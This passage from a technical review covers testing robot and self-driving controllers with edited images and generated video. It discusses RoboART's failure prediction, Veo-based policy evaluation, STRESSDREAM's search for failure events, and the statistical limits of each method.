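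A snowy image of this bend could pass all four checks, because the road has kept its shape, the picture matches its caption, and the precondition still holds. But a test that requires the original command would fail a controller for braking cautiously in the snow and pass one that keeps its speed. The controller that keeps its speed would also get round the bend in the simulator, because the tyres still grip as they do on a dry road.

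Whether an edit is valid also depends on what the controller controls. Fog doesn't change the correct steering angle, so a foggy image is a fair test for a network that only steers. If the network also sets the speed, the original speed is no longer correct, because the car should slow down when visibility drops.

If testers exclude such conditions, as Baresi and colleagues did with rain and snow, they never test the controller in some of the most dangerous weather. They could instead change the expected action along with the image. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that matches each driving scene to a metamorphic relation from a database before it edits the scene. With this approach, a tester could pair the instruction "make it rainy" with a rule that the car must drive more slowly than in the original scene. But a car that slows from 50 to 49 km/h before the snowy bend satisfies that rule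 and still slides off the road. To catch this failure, the tester has to specify how much the car must slow down. That requires an estimate of the road's grip, which the edited image doesn't provide.

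## Predicting a robot policy's failures from edited photographs

RoboART, the Google DeepMind tool whose image critic appears above, can also handle edits that change the correct action. It measures how unfamiliar an edited image is to the controller, rather than comparing commands, and uses this to predict how often the robot will fail. Majumdar and colleagues call this task predictive red teaming. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the predictive version, the tester must find the harmful changes and estimate how much each one lowers the success rate, without running the robot under those changes.

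### From an edited frame to a predicted success rate

Roboticists call a controller that maps observations to actions a policy. The policies in this study control an arm that grasps objects on a table, using one camera overhead and another on the wrist. RoboART needs access to the policy's network, its success rate in familiar (nominal) conditions, and the first camera frames of recorded demonstrations. It works in four steps:

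1. Imagen 3, a Google diffusion model, edits each frame according to a written instruction, such as one to add a person beside the table. A VLM discards poor edits.
2. The policy's network processes each edited frame õ, and RoboART reads out the vector φ(õ) that the network passes to the part that generates actions.
3. RoboART measures how far this vector is from the vectors of familiar frames.
4. It counts the share of edited frames beyond a threshold distance. The predicted success rate is one minus this share.

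The distance is an average over the k familiar frames oⱼ closest to the edited one:

s(õ) = (1/k) · Σⱼ [1 − φ(õ) · φ(oⱼ) / (‖φ(õ)‖ · ‖φ(oⱼ)‖)]

The fraction is a cosine, as in CLIP directional similarity, so the distance is 0 if two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. Because φ comes from the policy, a change to many pixels can still produce a small distance if the network is largely insensitive to that part of the image.

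The threshold τ comes from conformal prediction, a method for setting limits from past examples. Let R be the nominal success rate and n the number of familiar validation frames, which the policy did not see in training. RoboART sorts their distances and sets

τ = the ⌈(n + 1) · R⌉-th smallest distance

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a success rate of 65 percent and 100 validation frames, (100 + 1) × 0.65 = 65.65, so τ is the 66th smallest distance and 34 validation frames lie beyond it. Suppose the tester now edits 100 frames to show a different table height, and 90 of them lie beyond τ. RoboART then predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.90 = 10 percent. An edit that made no difference to φ would leave about 35 frames beyond τ and the prediction near 65 percent.

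Conformal prediction guarantees that a new familiar frame exceeds τ with probability at most 1 − R. This guarantee doesn't cover edited frames or whether the robot fails on the frames that RoboART flags. The frames come from a motion planner's demonstrations, so nobody knows which ones the policy itself would have failed on.

RoboART uses only the first frame from each camera because later frames depend on how the arm has moved, and the arm might move differently in the changed scene. It bases its prediction for the whole attempt, which can last about 30 seconds, on those first frames.

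### Twelve changes on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Both use diffusion to generate movements instead of images. One, a hybrid policy, chooses a single target position for the gripper when it is far from any object and leaves the path to a planner. Near the object, it switches to generating detailed arm movements. The other, a plain diffusion policy, generates detailed movements throughout. Each succeeded in about 65 percent of 30 nominal trials.

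The twelve changes were:

- red, green or blue light
- a red, green or blue mat under the objects instead of the usual pink one
- a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle on or near the mat
- a person close to the table
- a different table height

For each change, RoboART made its prediction from 100 edited frames, and the team then ran each policy at least 20 times under the real change. Including the nominal runs, they ran more than 500 hardware trials. They also applied the same distance measure to real first frames from the changed scenes, which tests the measure without image editing.

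| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited frames | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited frames | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real frames | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real frames | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The error is the absolute difference between the predicted and measured success rates, averaged over the twelve changes. An error of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

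### How much of the error is noise

The measured success rates are themselves uncertain. A rate measured in n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true rate. For p = 0.5 and 20 trials, this is 11 percentage points, so a robot that succeeds half the time could easily score between 28 and 72 percent. The measured rate would differ from the true rate by 9 percentage points on average, or by 5 if the true rate were 10 percent.

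The share of flagged frames also varies by chance. With 100 edited frames and rates near 50 percent, even a perfect method would have an average error of about 0.10 from the two sources of chance variation combined. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as could be expected from this experiment.

The plain diffusion policy's 0.19 is harder to explain by chance. For a single change, an error of this size is roughly within the noise of 20 trials, as Majumdar and colleagues say. But chance errors tend to even out over twelve changes, and under the same assumptions the average would rarely exceed 0.14. The nominal rate comes from only 30 trials, which adds an error of about 0.09 in the same direction to all twelve predictions, but this would raise the expected average only to about 0.12.

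A simple guess might have been as accurate for this policy. If the true rates were spread evenly between 10 and 65 percent, predicting 37.5 percent for every change would give an average error of 0.14. The tester would have to know the range in advance to make that guess, but the example shows that an error of 0.19 is too large for deciding whether a robot is ready for a particular room.

The rankings are better evidence for the method. The rank correlation is

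ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of changes and d is the difference between a change's predicted and measured rank. For twelve changes, a ρ of 0.8 means that ranks were typically off by about two places, and 0.7 means nearly three. With so few changes, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.4 for the hybrid policy and 0.2 for the other.

The twelve changes also fall into three groups. For the hybrid policy, Majumdar and colleagues report that changing the table height reduced performance severely, changing the light or mat colour reduced it moderately, and adding objects or people reduced it little. If the true ranking followed these groups exactly, a method that identified the groups but ordered the changes at random within each would score 0.81 on average. The reported 0.8 is therefore good evidence that RoboART can separate the groups, but weak evidence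 that it can rank changes within a group, such as blue and green light.

### A different table height and a person nearby

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the hybrid policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 percent. Having a person close to the table had little effect on the rate. Many people would expect the opposite, since the demonstrations had objects in many positions on the table, while a person changes a large part of the picture.

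A likely reason is that a change in table height changes where the gripper has to go, while a person nearby doesn't. Suppose the overhead camera is 1.2 metres above the table and the table rises by 5 centimetres. Everything on the table looks about 4 percent larger, and an object 30 centimetres from the centre of the view appears where one 31.3 centimetres out did before. A policy that learned positions at the old height would reach 1.3 centimetres too far out and 5 centimetres too low. The demonstrations varied positions across the table, which doesn't teach the policy to handle a change in height. They also included distracting objects and, apparently, people further away, so a person nearby may have been more familiar to the policy than it seems.

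RoboART predicted both results correctly, but text editing was only partly responsible. The instruction for the height condition changed the colour of the mat, and an ordinary zoom on the table area then simulated the new height. The new colour may have added to the predicted fall in performance.

### Why unfamiliar frames should lead to failure

A policy trained by imitation learns what to do on images like those in its demonstrations. An image close to a familiar frame has a similar φ, and the network will probably produce a similar action. Training has not determined what the network does on images further away, though it may still act correctly because networks can generalise. A robot can also drop an object in a familiar scene, and these policies failed on about 35 percent of nominal attempts.

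RoboART's prediction depends on these two kinds of exception balancing out. Let α be the share of flagged frames, a the failure rate on flagged frames, and b the failure rate on the rest. The true failure rate is

α · a + (1 − α) · b

but RoboART predicts α. In nominal conditions the threshold makes the two agree, whatever a and b are. For example, with α = 0.35 and a = 0.60, they agree if b is about 0.22. Now suppose an edit raises α to 0.90 and the other two rates stay the same. The robot would fail 56 percent of the time, and RoboART would predict 90 percent. The prediction can still be right if the edited frames lie so far beyond the threshold that the robot almost always fails on them, but nothing in the method ensures this.

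The real frames contain no editing errors, so they tested this link on its own. Even so, the average prediction error was twice as large as with edited frames for the hybrid policy and slightly larger for the other. Majumdar and colleagues point out that there were only about 20 real frames per change, against 100 edited ones. If the flagged share and the success rate varied independently, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.13, so chance probably explains much of the 0.20 but not all of it. Some of the accuracy on edited frames may then have come from errors that cancelled out, for instance if the distance measure flags too many frames and the edits look less strange to the policy than the real changes do.

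The 0.21 for the plain diffusion policy also depended on a manual adjustment. The standard threshold flagged most of the real frames from the changed scenes, so the team recalculated it as if the nominal success rate were 80 percent instead of 65. With 70 validation frames, this moved the threshold from the 47th smallest distance to the 57th. The team suspects that 70 frames were too few for this policy's φ, which has about 264,000 numbers, compared with 512 for the hybrid policy. A tester without real frames from the changed scenes would not have seen the problem.

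*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports a similar problem on real robots. When researchers set thresholds using only successful runs in familiar conditions, some detectors marked almost every run in a changed scene as a failure, including the successful ones.

The rank correlation also depends on the settings. Across the values of k and the numbers of familiar frames that Majumdar and colleagues tried, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the other policy. The main results use settings near the top of both ranges. Choosing those settings requires hardware results, which RoboART is supposed to make unnecessary.

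### Other tests of the link

In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) later tested whether unfamiliarity predicts the failure of individual runs. They recorded runs of a policy that follows written instructions, on two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks. They measured the distance from each camera frame to its ten nearest training frames and averaged it over the run. They scored how well this distance predicts failure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a larger distance than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

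The average score was 0.82 for whole runs but only 0.67 for single frames. Early frames of a run that later fails often look like those of a successful one, which is a problem for a method that uses only the first frame. But RoboART averages over 100 frames and only has to compare conditions, so it can work with a weaker signal than a detector that has to classify each run.

The score also depended on the task. When the robot had to unplug a network cable, failures were easy to see and the score for whole runs was 0.94. When it had to pull the lid off a pen, the usual failure was a correct grasp that slipped, and the score was 0.66.

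Where in the network the vector comes from matters even more. O'Mahoney and Havoutis got their best results with the output of the image encoder. When they took the vector after the language model had processed the image, the average fell to 0.57. On one benchmark the result was 0.31, which means failed runs usually looked more familiar than successful ones. RoboART takes φ from a point where the network has already combined the images with the instruction. That worked for two policies, but a tester with a different network would have to check whether it works there.

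Unfamiliarity predicts failure better when combined with a measure of how uncertain the policy's actions are. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures this uncertainty by repeatedly sampling the next actions for the same observation and calculating how scattered they are. Across five tasks, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes identified correctly) was 0.67 with unfamiliarity alone, 0.74 with scatter alone, and 0.78 when an alarm required both. Requiring both caught 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 35 percent of successful runs. Accepting either signal caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95 percent of successful runs.

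O'Mahoney and Havoutis found that the spread of a policy's actions predicted failure poorly, with a score of 0.58, but they measured spread by standard deviation. If a robot can go round an obstacle on either side, its actions will have a high standard deviation even though both routes work. Römer and colleagues use entropy, which stays low when the actions form a few tight clusters. RoboART could add this measure with little extra computation, since it already runs the policy on every edited frame.

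Another option is to ask a VLM which unfamiliar scenes are harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) does this for robots in operation, giving the VLM the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the unusual areas. One of the paper's examples of a harmless anomaly is someone walking in the background. In its soldering example, the VLM removed some false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. For predictive red teaming, such a filter could remove the most valuable findings, because a VLM relying on common sense might well dismiss a change that looks harmless, such as a table a few centimetres higher.

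### Mismatched cameras, missing shadows and hidden changes

Imagen edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a bin can have a different shape or position in each. The policy combines both views and was not trained on mismatched ones. The mismatch alone could increase the distance and make RoboART predict too many failures. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a three-dimensional model of the scene, for example one made with Gaussian splatting, and rendering both views from it.

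Edited lighting is also only approximate. For coloured light, the instruction is to tint the lower half of the overhead image and the whole wrist image. Real lamps also change the shadows, which the edits leave unchanged. A policy that uses shadows to judge where an object touches the table could fail under a real lamp even if it looks safe in the prediction.

Some changes don't show in the image. If someone fills an empty can with sand, the first frame looks the same, so φ doesn't change and RoboART still predicts 65 percent. The same is true of a worn gripper pad or an oily surface that doesn't shine.

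For such cases a tester needs a physics simulator or the real robot. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to search for object shapes that cause failures. A VLM picks points on a digital model of the object, the program moves them to deform it, and the simulated robot tries the task. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and varies them further. On a real arm, shapes found this way cut the success rate from 90 percent to as little as 22.5 percent. The simulator reproduces slipping and jamming, which distances between photographs cannot measure, but it requires a digital model of every object and a simulation of the task.

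### Using the distance to choose new training data

Predictions that only rank conditions can still guide data collection. Majumdar and colleagues trained the hybrid policy further on about an hour of demonstrations from each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, and its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. Retraining changes φ, so the tester has to recalculate the distances and the threshold. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking predictions against real outcomes again after a policy update, because the new policy may reach situations that the earlier check did not cover.

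Zha, Badithela and colleagues, including Majumdar, use the same kind of distance to decide what data to record next in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025). They train several versions of a policy with different amounts of data on factors such as lighting or camera position, and extrapolate how much more data of each kind would help. Measuring every version's success rate on a robot takes 10 to 20 trials for each kind of change. To avoid these trials, a variant of the method replaces the success rate with the average similarity between first frames from the target environment and the training frames.

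The next table gives both variants' success rates (%) on three simulated tasks after retraining with an even split of the new demonstrations.

| Task | New demonstrations | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by measured success | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 20 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 56.1 |
| Peg insertion | 20 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| Pulling a cube with a tool | 20 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 57.7 |
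| Pick and place | 100 | 74.1 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Peg insertion | 100 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 49.5 |
| Pulling a cube with a tool | 100 | 73.4 | 83.4 | 78.5 |

Zha and colleagues write that similarity consistently beat the simpler strategies, but in the last row it did worse than an even split. Overall it came close to measured success, which supports using it to set priorities. The first frames came from the target environments themselves, so the experiment doesn't test image editing. Someone still has to set up and photograph each scene, though the robot doesn't have to attempt the task.

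Edited first frames can also be used to start a longer test. *RoboWorld* (2026) edits 175 recorded first frames to show eight places where robot trials are impractical, including a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. People then removed the unusable edits, which left 746 starting images. From each image, a video model generates what the cameras would see as the policy acts. Google's robotics researchers also use a video model this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

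## Testing controllers inside generated video

RoboART's predictions stop at the first frames of each attempt. A video world model continues from those frames by generating the camera video that would result from the policy's actions.

### A loop without a physics engine

A video world model W replaces both the simulator and the image generator that Baresi and colleagues combined. If hₜ is the video so far, each round has three steps:

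- the policy chooses its next actions from the latest frames, uₜ = π(õₜ)
- the model generates the next few frames, õₜ₊₁ = W(hₜ, uₜ, p, z)
- the new frames join the video, which becomes hₜ₊₁

As before, p is a text prompt and z is random noise. The loop has no state x, so no program can read off the car's distance from the lane centre. A person or a VLM has to watch the video and decide whether the run met the requirement.

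Errors build up because the video model's input increasingly consists of its own output. If one segment shows a cup two centimetres too far left, the policy reaches for it there and the next segment continues from that position. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models on eight robot tasks, where a complete run took about 20 to 30 segments. Over 40 seconds, general-purpose video models often began plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Giving the model a memory that always includes the first frame slowed this decay. Even rare errors matter in runs this long. If each segment had a 2 percent chance of an error that changes the outcome, about 40 percent of 25-segment runs would contain at least one.

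The generated video also has to reflect the controller's actions. If it didn't, every policy would get the same result, however realistic the video looked. Ma, Wang and colleagues fed actions to the same video model in different ways and scored how closely the robot arm in the generated video followed its real path. The score was 0.158 with no action input, 0.162 when the actions entered through cross-attention, 0.257 with a ControlNet, and 0.353 when maps of the intended movement were joined directly to the noisy latent.

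Some common measures of video quality give high scores to frozen video because its background is perfectly steady. Background steadiness correlated at −0.45 with people's ratings of the generated runs, while the consistency of the main objects correlated at 0.88. People rated each run from 0 to 3, giving two points for the correct outcome and one for a convincing video, so part of the link with visual quality is built into the scale.

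The *GigaWorld-1* team trained a VLM to replace the human raters. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people for 87.8 percent and a score within one point for 99.2 percent. However, an error of one point can change whether a run is judged correct, because the step from 2 to 1 separates a correct outcome from a wrong one.

### Robot policies in the Veo simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google's robotics researchers compared this kind of test with more than 1,600 real trials. They fine-tuned the text-to-video model Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it generates video from a current image and a series of future robot poses. The policies control a two-armed robot with four cameras. Veo generates all four views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent with one another.

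To test a changed scene, the team works in five steps:

1. An instruction editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the overhead view, for example by adding a pink brush.
2. A second fine-tuned version of Veo 2 generates the other three views from the edited one.
3. If necessary, the team changes the robot's instruction, for example from putting a banana in a bowl to putting the brush there.
4. The policy and the video model take turns for eight seconds.
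5. A person marks the run as a success or a failure.

Completing the other views from one edited picture reduces the mismatches between cameras that RoboART's separate edits could produce.

The team first compared eight versions of a policy in familiar scenes, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typing errors or were in Spanish. Predicted and real success rates had a strong linear relationship, but the predicted rates were lower.

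To score the rankings, the team used a measure that penalises a wrong order according to how much it matters. With n policies and real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if the prediction puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Take three policies with real rates of 70, 60 and 30 percent and predicted rates of 40, 45 and 10 percent. The first two are the wrong way round and differ by 0.10 in reality, so V = (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.07. A perfect ranking gives 0.

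Next, the team tested the policy that did best in familiar scenes under four types of change: a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, a coloured cloth as background, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. They recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. The video model predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. V was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With only four points, unrelated numbers would correlate this strongly about 7 percent of the time, so this is modest evidence by itself.

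When five policies were compared under each type of change, the predictions closely tracked real success rates for the cloth and the toys. They were less informative for unfamiliar objects because every policy did badly with them.

A simulator can rank policies well even if its success rates are too low. Suppose the video model spoils a share a of the runs that would really have succeeded, and turns a share b of the real failures into successes. The predicted success rate is then

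R · (1 − a) + (1 − R) · b = b + R · (1 − a − b)

The predicted success rate is linear in R, so it ranks the policies correctly as long as a and b are the same for all of them and sum to less than 1. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, policies that really succeed 70 and 60 percent of the time get predictions of 43.5 and 38 percent. But if the better policy touches small objects more often and the model therefore shows half of its successes as failures, its prediction falls to 36.5 percent and the order reverses. The Google team found contact with small objects hard to generate. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one.

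The videos also show how a policy fails, which RoboART's distances cannot. For example, when told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the policy reached for the banana. Reaching for the wrong object accounted for a significant share of its failures with unfamiliar objects.

### Red teaming for unsafe behaviour

For safety tests, the team generated table scenes paired with requests and filtered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, judging the danger required both the picture and the request, and the situation was ambiguous or put a person within reach. It left out requests that are dangerous whatever the robot does, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those before the robot moves.

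In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were still inside. Researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

A test that measures only success would miss the scissors, because the robot closed the laptop. RoboART would miss them too unless they made the first frame look unfamiliar. The examples show that video tests can find real hazards without endangering anyone. But the team doesn't report how many scenes it tried or how many hazards seen in video did not occur on the real robot, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

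### Steering the video towards a written event

The Veo tests set up a scene and let the model generate what happens next, so finding a rare failure can take a long time. If a model generates a spill in 2 percent of videos for a given movement, ten videos have only an 18 percent chance of showing one. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 150 videos.

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for an event that the tester describes in words, such as "a collision occurs". It adjusts the video model's starting noise until the event appears. The sampler is deterministic, like DDIM, so once the past frames and the actions are fixed, the starting noise z determines the whole video.

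After each video, a VLM answers whether the event occurred. The score compares the probabilities of its two possible answers:

C_event = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the score rises from −2.2 to 2.2. Unlike a plain yes or no, this score has a gradient, so the method can calculate which small change to the video would increase it. Each step moves the noise accordingly:

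zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + η · ∇(C_event + C_typical)

Here η is the step size, and C_typical keeps the noise close to what the model saw in training.

Computing the exact gradient for the driving model takes too much memory because it means working backwards through 50 denoising steps. Seo and colleagues instead calculate how the score changes with the finished video and move the noise in the same direction. This assumes that changing one part of the noise mainly changes the same part of the video. On a smaller robot model, where they could compute both, the approximation raised the VLM's score but the exact gradient did not. They suspect that the exact gradient fades or loses precision over so many steps.

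### Three terms that keep the noise typical

Without C_typical, the search can find noise that raises the score but produces nonsense, such as people who blur or turn into vehicles. This happens because the model has learned to denoise only random samples, which have very regular properties in high dimensions.

The first of the three terms concerns length. A noise sample of D independent numbers almost always has a length close to √D. The driving model uses D = 921,600, so √D is 960, and more than 99.99 percent of samples have a length between 957 and 963. The first term penalises any other length:

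C_norm = −(‖z‖ − √D)²

Length alone isn't enough. If every number in z were exactly 1, the length would be 960, but the "noise" would be a uniform grey picture. The second term therefore looks for numbers that depend on one another. It shuffles z, cuts it into blocks zⱼ of k numbers, and averages the products of the numbers within each block:

C_iso = −(1/k) · ‖average of zⱼzⱼᵀ − I‖²

For independent numbers, the average is close to the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the grey picture, every entry is 1.

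A chessboard of +1 and −1 would pass both tests, because shuffling destroys the pattern. The third term catches it by measuring how strongly z varies at each spatial frequency, from broad patches to fine detail. Random noise has about the same power everywhere, while the chessboard has all its power at the finest scale. With the frequencies grouped into B bands of power p_b, the term is

C_spec = −(1/B) · Σ (p_b − p̄)²

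where p̄ is the average power. The weighted sum of the three terms is C_typical.

In a small test, Seo and colleagues removed the terms in turn and measured how far the generated pictures were from the training data. Higher numbers mean the pictures were less like that data.

| Method | Distance score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 167.1 |
| Steering with all three terms | 171.7 |
| Without the frequency term | 172.2 |
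| Without the independence term | 187.3 |
| Without the length term | 206.1 |
| Without any of the terms | 696.6 |

The frequency term made almost no difference here. It may matter more for the driving model, whose noise has 900 times as many numbers.

### A toy car with known dynamics

This small test used a simulated car whose true behaviour the researchers knew. The car drove at 1 metre per second and received a steering command every 0.05 seconds, but 20 percent of the time it turned the opposite way. It failed if it came within 25 centimetres of the centre of the area.

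Seo and colleagues trained a video model on 4,000 random drives and tested it on 5,000 other starting positions and command sequences. For each, they simulated the true car 10,000 times and recorded whether it ever entered the circle. They then checked whether ten steps of steering could produce a failure on video.

Steering found most of the possible failures and seldom produced a false one for a safe sequence. Choosing the worst of ten random videos missed many rare failures. Without C_typical, the method produced false failures for many safe sequences. So did classifier guidance, which pushes the picture towards failure at each denoising step instead of changing the starting noise.

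This is good evidence that the search can stay within what is possible. But the test used a trained distance score instead of a VLM, and the exact gradient instead of the shortcut, so it doesn't show that the VLM or the shortcut works. It also treats all possible failures alike, so a sequence that fails once in 10,000 drives counts the same as one that fails every second drive.

### Robot and driving results

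For robot arms, Seo and colleagues used the video model Ctrl-World on six tasks, including stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 250 recordings per task, including both successes and failures. They then gave it the first images and the actions from 100 other failed attempts, and people judged whether the generated video showed a failure. Steering raised recall, the share of these failures that people identified in the video, from 54 to 94 percent.

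Recall alone can mislead, because a method that always predicted failure would score 100 percent. Steering also produced failures for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these attempts were risky and had succeeded by luck. That is plausible, but the way to check is to repeat the same movements on the robot.

Their retraining experiment provides indirect support. They fine-tuned a robot policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving little weight to those that steering could turn into failures. The policy's success rate rose from 39 percent to 71 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap over 20 runs on each of six tasks, so the demonstrations given little weight were probably riskier to imitate.

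The driving tests used Vista, which generates 2.5 seconds of front-camera video for a given path. The researchers chose 100 recorded scenes from eight categories, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car merging, and 200 scenes just before a collision. In every scene, the event actually happened within the next 2.5 seconds.

Videos from 20 steps of steering matched the written event better than the best of 20 random videos. On five examples of rare events, 20 steps also beat the best of 40 random videos. Other models scored these results, because a search can produce videos that the VLM guiding it wrongly scores highly. Picture quality fell slightly in later steps, and fell further without C_typical. One search took about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

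The search covers only a small part of the possible videos. The algorithm limits each step to a length of 1, so 20 steps move the noise by at most about 20, but two random noise samples are typically 1,358 apart. If one search finds no collision, another that starts from different noise may still find one.

### Asking for rain or asking for a crash

A prompt can describe a condition, such as "heavy rain", or an outcome, such as "a collision". A tester who asks for rain sets part of the environment E before the run begins, so the share of runs in which the policy fails estimates P(failure | rain) within the video model. However, the prompt may change more than the view. If other drivers slow down in the model's rainy training recordings, they will probably slow down in the generated rain too.

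When a tester asks for a collision, the failure itself becomes part of the request. By Bayes' rule,

P(video | actions, collision) ∝ P(collision | video) · P(video | actions)

Every video from the distribution on the left contains a collision, however unlikely that collision was, so a successful search doesn't show how often the controller would crash. It suggests that a crash is possible under the video model after those actions, and even that may be wrong.

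For example, a car might follow another, both travelling at 10 metres per second. The following car's planned path keeps this speed for 2.5 seconds, or 25 metres. The search produces a video in which the car ahead brakes and the two collide. If the gap was 15 metres, the car ahead had to stop within 10 metres, which takes firm but possible braking of 5 m/s². If the gap was 20 metres, it had to stop within 5 metres, which takes 10 m/s², but tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 manage only about 6.9 m/s². The second collision is therefore physically impossible and an artefact of the video model. The two videos may look much the same, and VLMs estimate distance poorly.

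Seo and colleagues test a fixed series of actions in an open loop, so the policy never receives the generated images. Even the possible collision therefore doesn't yet show a weakness of the controller. A controller that detected the brake lights and began braking at 6.9 m/s² half a second later would stop after about 12 metres. The car ahead would come to rest 25 metres from where the controller's car started, so the two wouldn't collide. To find out whether the policy crashes, the tester has to feed it the generated frames and let it respond.

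A fixed series of actions is a fairer test when the robot can't undo its mistake. Once the robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above the table, no later movement can prevent a spill. In the examples Seo and colleagues show, steering produced spills from an open bag of beans, but not from a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets.

A tester can also run the same search on alternative actions. Seo and colleagues express this as choosing the actions whose worst plausible video is least bad:

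u* = argmin over u of max over z of C(W(h, u, z))

If the search finds a collision when the car keeps its speed but not when it brakes early, the original plan was probably risky. If it finds a collision for every alternative, including standing still, the other driver or the video model is more likely to be the cause.

A video model that cannot generate crashes can also make a dangerous plan look safe. Before Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Vista on collision videos, steering could not make it generate a crash. In one example, the other vehicle disappeared instead. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the model can generate the event in similar scenes.

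### Joining a traffic simulator to an image generator

Some driving platforms avoid part of this problem by using a traffic simulator to move the vehicles and the generator only to produce the camera images. DriveArena does this with the simulator SUMO. *Driving in Corner Case*, whose loop with MetaDrive is described above, also makes one of the other vehicles aggressive.

It runs each traffic scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the planner drives, and the platform stores the planner's path. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles, and the platform scores each as

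P(path) · γ^(w·(t − 1)) · e^(−v·J)

P(path) is the path's predicted probability, t is the time step at which the path would hit the planner's stored path, and J measures how jerky the movement is. Because γ is below 1, earlier collisions score higher. The constants w and v set how much the timing and the jerkiness count. In the second run, the vehicle follows the highest-scoring path.

This is also a request for a collision, but the simulator computes the physics and the planner can react. Over 500 scenes, the planner UniAD's completion rate fell from 87 to 40 percent, and VAD's fell from 81 to 41 percent. Both planners stayed within the drivable area as reliably as before, so the additional failures were mainly collisions.

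The generated images may have contributed. The next table shows how well UniAD detected objects and marked the drivable area on real images and on images generated for the same scenes. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Images | Object detection score | Drivable area overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 37.9 | 69.2 |
| *Driving in Corner Case* | 18.5 | 63.1 |
| DriveArena | 16.4 | 62.5 |
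| MagicDrive | 14.5 | 54.6 |

UniAD's detection score fell by half, while its perception of the road changed much less. *Driving in Corner Case* attributes the collisions to the aggressive traffic and not to image quality, partly because the planners did well in calm traffic with the same generator. But the experiment can't separate the two causes, because a planner that overlooks a nearby car may avoid a collision in calm traffic and still crash when that car cuts in.

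### World models at Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA

Waymo (2026) presents a world model that generates camera images and LiDAR data, adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for interactive scenes. Engineers can choose the car's driving actions, set the layout of roads, traffic signals and other road users, and use text to change the weather or time of day or to describe an entire scene. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

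Waymo also uses the model to simulate what would have happened if its car had gone ahead instead of yielding. The result depends on the model's prediction of how other drivers would have responded, which no recording of the original drive can confirm. Longer scenes take more computation and are harder to keep stable, so Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same division between large teacher models and more efficient students that run most of the simulations. The 2026 announcement gives no figures on how closely the software's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road.

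The British company Wayve launched its model GAIA-3 in December 2025. Wayve designed it specifically to evaluate end-to-end driving systems (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). According to EVMagz, it has 15 billion parameters, generates "what-if" versions of dangerous situations, and can test whether a system handles changed visual conditions.

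NVIDIA provides more evidence for its own model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) and an accompanying article. A separate program, AlpaSim, tracks the car and the traffic. At each step, OmniDreams generates the next few camera images from a text prompt, its own recent frames and the new positions from AlpaSim. NVIDIA trained it on 21,000 hours of driving. On 16 processors it generates four camera views at 105 frames per second, and its runs last several minutes without obvious visual collapse. A prompt can turn the same drive into a night or snow scene.

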